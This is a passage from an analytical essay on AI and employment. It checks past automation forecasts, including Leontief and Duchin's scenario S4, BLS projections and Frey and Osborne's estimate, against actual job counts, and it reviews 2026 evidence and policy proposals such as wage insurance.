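Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy and that the other 15 percent of spending goes to things like elder care, surgery, therapy and live performance. He assumes that at least 30 percent of that remaining spending pays for human labor. Labor's share of total spending, S, is then at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5 percent.

He calls this the lowest possible bound, but both numbers are assumptions, and either could be lower. Zero is also a strange test, because farms still had about 3 million horses and mules in 1960, so by this standard even horses had not been replaced. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts labor's present share of income at 60 percent. If that share fell to 4.5 percent, the economy would have to grow about thirteenfold to keep total pay at its current level. A small number of star performers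 might collect much of that pay.

Albrecht is more persuasive about where people spend the money that automation saves them. As goods became cheaper, Americans spent more on services, which involve more human labor. He cites research that attributes over 75 percent of such shifts to rising incomes, and an experiment in which exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44 percent and of AI-made art by 21 percent. He also fairly presents the view of the economist Philip Trammell, who expects AI to keep inventing products that compete for the same money. Trammell compares this to original Coca-Cola, whose share of the soda market fell from half to under a fifth as new drinks appeared.

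Of all the replies, this one is the most likely to hold if AI can do the new tasks. Someone who wants a human therapist or a live singer is paying partly for the person, which a machine with the same skills can't provide. Horses kept a few jobs in racing and pony rides for a similar reason, and people should keep many more because the customers are people too. But surgery probably doesn't belong on Albrecht's list, because most patients want the operation to succeed and would accept a machine that did it better, once the law allowed it.

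Albrecht concedes that if AI were a perfect substitute for human labor, firms would use only AI if it were even slightly cheaper. He writes in *Why Humans Are (Probably) Not Headed for the Glue Factory*, a shorter version of the essay published by Truth on the Market, that this assumption "does almost all the analytical work". Defenders of the horse comparison agree with him about the assumption's importance but disagree about how likely it is to come true.

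### The Goldman Sachs estimate

The Fortune article presents a forecast by two Goldman Sachs analysts, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, as an answer to Leontief. According to Edwards, they estimate that AI could automate 25 percent of work hours in the United States. They expect labor productivity to rise by 15 percent and 6 to 7 percent of jobs to disappear as firms adopt AI. Unemployment would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points, or a million people, at its peak.

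The last figure is so much smaller because most displaced workers would already have found other jobs. If adoption took ten years, for example, and each displaced worker needed a year to find work, about 0.65 percent of the workforce would be jobless because of AI at any one time. If each needed three years, the share would be nearly 2 percent.

Briggs and Dong expect new occupations to appear because new ones have appeared before. Only 40 percent of today's workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago. This is Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument about new tasks, and it has the same weakness. The forecast also relies on the link between productivity and job loss seen with past technologies, none of which was a general substitute for people. It may be a good estimate for the coming years, but it assumes that AI will not become such a substitute, which is the possibility the horse comparison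 raises.

In a paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues work out three scenarios to 2030 without predicting how fast AI will advance. In the mildest, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Most cognitive workers still have jobs in 2030 even in that scenario, but losses could continue after that, since horses took about forty years to disappear from American farms.

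## How the predictions turned out and what they say about forecasting AI

Leontief expected unemployment to keep rising after 1982, but the official annual average fell from 9.7 percent that year to 5.6 percent in 1995 and 4.0 percent in 2000. It rose again in later recessions and came back down after each one.

Leontief's longer-run claim is harder to score. Conversable Economist quotes an April 1983 newsletter article in which he called it "a simple fact that fewer people will be needed". Because the prediction has no date, no single year's figures can refute it, and he would deserve only modest credit if it came true in the 2030s.

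Leontief's predictions about incomes were more accurate. In the same article, he expected markets to distribute the benefits of the new machines badly. Taylor concludes that inequality did rise and low-skilled workers did lose ground, although technology is only one of several likely causes.

### Office jobs and scenario S4

The table compares S4, the scenario in which Leontief and Duchin assumed full employment, with official counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Alpert and Auyer (2003) used the same counts for 2000 to grade the Bureau's own forecasts in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*.

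| Jobs (thousands) | S4 for 1995 | Actual 1995 | Actual 2000 | S4 change, 1982–95 | Actual change, 1984–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 143,753 | 130,009 | 143,786 | +34.0% | +21.8% |
| Clerical workers | 17,786 | 23,710 | 25,564 | −1.4% | +20.5% |
| Secretaries, typists and stenographers | 4,592 | 4,170 | 3,954 | −7.2% | +0.6% |
| Bank tellers | 404 | 545 | 555 | −18.2% | +9.7% |
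| Cashiers | 2,186 | 3,080 | 3,289 | +39.4% | +52.8% |
| Farming (official counts add forestry and fishing) | 4,761 | 3,779 | 3,998 | +45.6% | −0.5% |

The levels are only roughly comparable because occupational definitions changed. Leontief and Duchin start with 4.95 million secretaries, far more than the Bureau's 3.05 million for 1984. Their figure probably includes typists and stenographers, so the table adds those workers to the official counts. Older classifications also treated cashiers as clerical workers, while the Bureau's later one puts them in sales.

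The economy reached S4's total for 1995 only in 2000. That is no sign of technological unemployment, because the total was an assumption.

S4 was most clearly wrong about clerical work. It projected a slight decline, but clerical employment grew by a fifth. In 1995 the country had nearly six million more clerical workers than S4 projected, and they held 18 percent of all jobs instead of 12 percent. The Bureau's forecast of 26.5 percent growth from 1982 was much closer. Some clerical occupations grew very fast between 1988 and 2000, when the number of receptionists rose by 64 percent and the number of bill collectors more than doubled.

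Leontief and Duchin were right, though, that employment of secretaries and typists would fall, but it fell later than they predicted. Employment in the group was flat until 1995, but in 2000 it was 12 percent lower than in 1988. Over those twelve years, the number of typists and word processors fell from 985,000 to 482,000. The Bureau had projected a fall of only 6 percent for them and growth for the group as a whole. Its projection for the group was more than a million jobs too high. Alpert and Auyer concede that the Bureau's economists had underestimated office automation.

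Many secretaries kept their title while their work changed. Before office computers, they answered phones, took shorthand, filed and typed. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), clerical workers today still type but do little of the rest, and have taken on jobs such as expense accounting and event planning. Leontief and Duchin could calculate how much typing time a machine would save, but their labor coefficients could not represent the other work a secretary might do with that time.

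S4 was wrong about other occupations in both directions. It projected that the number of bank tellers would fall, but it rose. It projected that the number of telephone operators would hold steady, but the number of switchboard, directory assistance and central office operators fell by 16 percent between 1988 and 2000. Leontief's 1979 warning, which used switchboard operators as its example of a disappearing job, was more accurate on this point than the model.

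The projected 46 percent rise in farm employment did not happen. The number of farmworkers fell by 17 percent between 1988 and 2000. Alpert and Auyer attribute the official farm group's apparent growth between 1995 and 2000 to new occupational definitions.

### Can a scenario be wrong?

Leontief and Duchin could fairly say that S4 was a scenario, not a forecast. S4 assumed that technologies other than computers would not improve, but they did, so the employment figures for 1995 refute it only if it is read as a forecast. Its assumptions can still be checked individually.

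Alpert and Auyer examined how much of the error in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2000 came from industry sizes and how much from the mix of occupations within each industry. They recalculated the projections once with the actual industry sizes and the projected mix, and once with the actual mix and the projected sizes. The mix of occupations is close to what Leontief and Duchin's labor coefficients measure.

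The Bureau's original projection for typists was 92 percent too high. Replacing its projected mix of occupations within each industry with the actual mix cuts the error to 12 percent, while replacing its projected industry sizes with the actual sizes raises the error to 129 percent. The Bureau's economists had therefore misjudged how much typing labor each industry would need, which Leontief and Duchin had tried to estimate from studies of word processors.

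The Bureau's projection for bank tellers missed by less than 2 percent, but only because two mistakes canceled out. Correcting either half of the projection alone raises the error, to 15 percent in one case and 18 percent in the other. A forecaster can evidently get an occupation's employment right without understanding how technology is affecting it. Testing S4 in the same way would require running the model with the actual industry output of 1995 and comparing the labor it calculates industries would need with the labor they used.

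The Bureau's wider record suggests how accurate such forecasts can be. Across 338 occupations, its projections for 2000 were off by an average of 23 percent. It got the direction of change right for about 70 percent of them, but predicted only 32 of the 106 declines. It also misjudged automation. It expected machines to hold down the number of laborers and hand packers, and bar code readers to slow the hiring of cashiers, but all of these occupations grew much faster than projected. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, reviewed fifty years of changing methods and found that the Bureau got broad trends fairly right but had not become more accurate.

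### The 47 percent estimate

The most famous estimate since Leontief's comes from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. At a workshop in 2013, they and a group of machine-learning experts labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on the labels and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They classified occupations above 70 percent as high risk, and these accounted for 47 percent of American jobs.

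Frey and Osborne's figure measures exposure, meaning the number of jobs in occupations that computers might be able to take over. It is not a forecast of how many people will lose their jobs. The misreading is understandable, because Frey and Osborne also wrote that computers were likely to replace these occupations "relatively soon".

The estimated share of jobs at high risk also depends on the method. Arntz and colleagues put the American share at 9 percent in 2016, and explained the gap by the different tasks that people in the same occupation do. Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, think that the type of statistical model matters more. They surveyed 35 Austrian experts about 100 common occupations and compared models trained on yes-or-no labels with models trained on the share of experts who said yes. The yes-or-no models put many more jobs at high risk.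 For example, if six experts in ten think that machines will take over an occupation's main tasks, the majority label is yes, but the share is 0.6, which is below the high-risk line.

The National Academies checked Frey and Osborne's estimate against employment in accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation, all of which the two had given a 97 percent or higher probability of automation. Employment in these services grew by 19 percent in the seven years after the estimate was published. It doubled from 0.6 million in 1990 to 1.2 million in 2024, growing more than twice as fast as nonfarm employment.

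The figures are less conclusive than they look, because they appear to count everyone who works at accounting firms, whatever their job, and to leave out bookkeepers at other kinds of companies. Alpert and Auyer's counts by occupation show that between 1988 and 2000 the number of accountants and auditors rose by 13 percent, while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell by 6 percent. Accounting firms may have grown partly by taking over work that clerks at other companies used to do. Still, neither set of numbers shows anything like the disappearance of the field.

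*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is a broader check. It compares Frey and Osborne's scores with employment in 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024.

| Frey and Osborne's rating | Occupations | Average change in employment | Average change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate risk | 18 | −6% | +21% |
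| Low risk | 16 | +8% | +22% |

The ratings had some value, since employment fell on average in the two riskier groups and rose in the safest. But the changes varied widely between occupations. In the high-risk group, employment fell by 51 percent for telemarketers and rose by 131 percent for fashion models. The group averages are unweighted, so modeling counts as much as any other occupation despite its small size. Without it, average employment in the high-risk group would have fallen by about 6 percent, the same as in the moderate group.

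Broady and colleagues also used a newer measure of exposure, based on 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. Over the five years, employment rose by 4 percent in the occupations where Copilot was most applicable and fell by about 1 percent in those where it was least applicable. The 70 occupations came from the top and bottom of the Copilot ranking, so they are not a representative sample. The pandemic fell in the middle of the period, most of which came before businesses had chatbots, so the results are weak evidence of what AI will do later. They do show that exposure alone is a bad guide to which jobs shrink first.

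### Underestimating AI while overestimating job loss

AI can already do a good deal of professional work, although the record of past predictions might suggest that people exaggerate technology. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes GDPval, an OpenAI test with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take a person seven hours on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as equal to or better than human work 83 percent of the time. AI did far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects that take a person several days. The best system in March 2026 matched human quality on only about 4 percent of them, though newer models have come out since.

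Tests like these measure what AI can do. Employment depends on other things as well. For a single occupation,

jobs after ÷ jobs before = (1 − a × s)(1 + g)

where a is the share of the work for which people use AI, s is the share of labor it saves there, and g is the growth in how much of the product or service customers buy.

A forecaster might expect AI to save 20 percent of the labor on 40 percent of the work, and sales to grow by 5 percent. Employment would then fall by about 3 percent (0.92 × 1.05 = 0.966). If AI instead saves 50 percent of the labor on that work, and a cheaper service raises sales by 30 percent, employment rises by 4 percent (0.80 × 1.30 = 1.04). The forecaster would have underestimated AI and still been too pessimistic about jobs. Better AI does not guarantee more jobs, though, because employment would have fallen by 16 percent if sales had grown by only 5 percent.

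Radiology is the standard example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 approved AI imaging products, and that hospitals are short of radiologists. An aging population needs more scans, and besides reading them, radiologists check patient histories, judge urgency and sign reports.

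Forecasters have also overestimated what machines would be able to do. The economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

The formula also shows why growing demand may not preserve jobs when AI saves most of the labor. If AI saves 90 percent of the labor in an occupation, customers have to buy ten times as much to keep everyone employed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that people would move to the remaining 10 percent of the job and become ten times as productive. Demand could grow that much in software, but it is hard to imagine the same for tax preparation.

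### The labor market in 2026

Amodei had been much gloomier in May 2025, when he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market so far. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his evidence. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Anthropic's model Claude than among other workers.

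McCrory does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within the next year. The headline goes further than his forecast, because Amodei's five-year period runs until 2030. In June 2026 Amodei returned to his more pessimistic view and said that lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology.

The most worrying evidence concerns young people. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to track employment by age and occupation. Tawil cites their finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. There was no such decline among older workers in the same occupations.

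McCrory and the Stanford researchers could both be right. If these young workers made up 2 percent of the workforce, for example, a 16 percent loss of jobs among them would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the national unemployment rate, even if none of them found other work. The rise would be smaller still because many would take a different job or stay in education.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. A review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, contrasts the Stanford result with a study of government survey data in which unemployment rose less in exposed occupations than in others. The review also cites research showing that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, when interest rates were rising and ChatGPT had not yet been released. Companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic may have cut back in the same occupations. Researchers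 also disagree about how to measure exposure, and some office jobs rank high on exposure but low on actual use of AI.

Brookings calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is premature to claim that AI has harmed particular groups. That is a reasonable reading of the statistics, but it offers little reassurance. Earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data, and today's data reflect the effects of weaker AI systems than the ones employers are now buying.

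Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, worries more about complacency. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did in his time. He thinks AI could do 95 percent of his work as a junior staffer in the 1990s but could not replace him as chair, a job that was mostly meetings, briefings and testimony. He warns that "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs" could keep people from facing hard choices, but stresses that the risks are not certain.

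Furman also gives a good example of what exposure measures leave out. The National Economic Council, another White House office, hires similar junior economists, but its staff spend their days running meetings and building coalitions. He therefore thinks most of them are safer than even senior staff at the Council of Economic Advisers. His evidence is one person's experience of two unusual offices, and he is judging what AI could do rather than what employers will choose to do.

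### Distrust the forecasts or prepare anyway

Commentators draw two main lessons from this history. The first is to distrust long-range forecasts of job loss. Leontief, Frey and Osborne, and Hinton all were too quick to infer what would happen to workers from what machines could do, or let their readers infer it. Predictions of mass unemployment have a poor record, and a government that had closed its radiology programs in 2016 would regret it now.

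The other lesson is to prepare, because the past may be a poor guide to a technology that could replace people in a much wider range of work. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement organized by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. They wrote that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). They listed large-scale job displacement as a possible risk and higher living standards as a possible gain, but did not forecast unemployment. They called for institutions that steer AI toward complementing people, but did not specify which institutions.

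Leontief made the same argument in 1982, writing that past experience "cannot serve as a reliable guide" to technological change. He was wrong about the decades that followed. Today's economists may still be right, but they need to support the claim with evidence about AI itself. The GDPval result provides some, since one model did well on tasks from many occupations. There is much less evidence that employers can replace whole jobs.

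The two lessons conflict less than they seem to. Anyone who distrusts forecasts of mass unemployment should also distrust forecasts of little change, since the Bureau made that mistake about typists. Some preparations don't depend on knowing which forecast is right. Tawil recommends better data, trials of training programs, and trials of wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job. Wage insurance costs little if few people lose their jobs. It would not be enough if AI left many people unable to find work, because it pays only those who find a new job.
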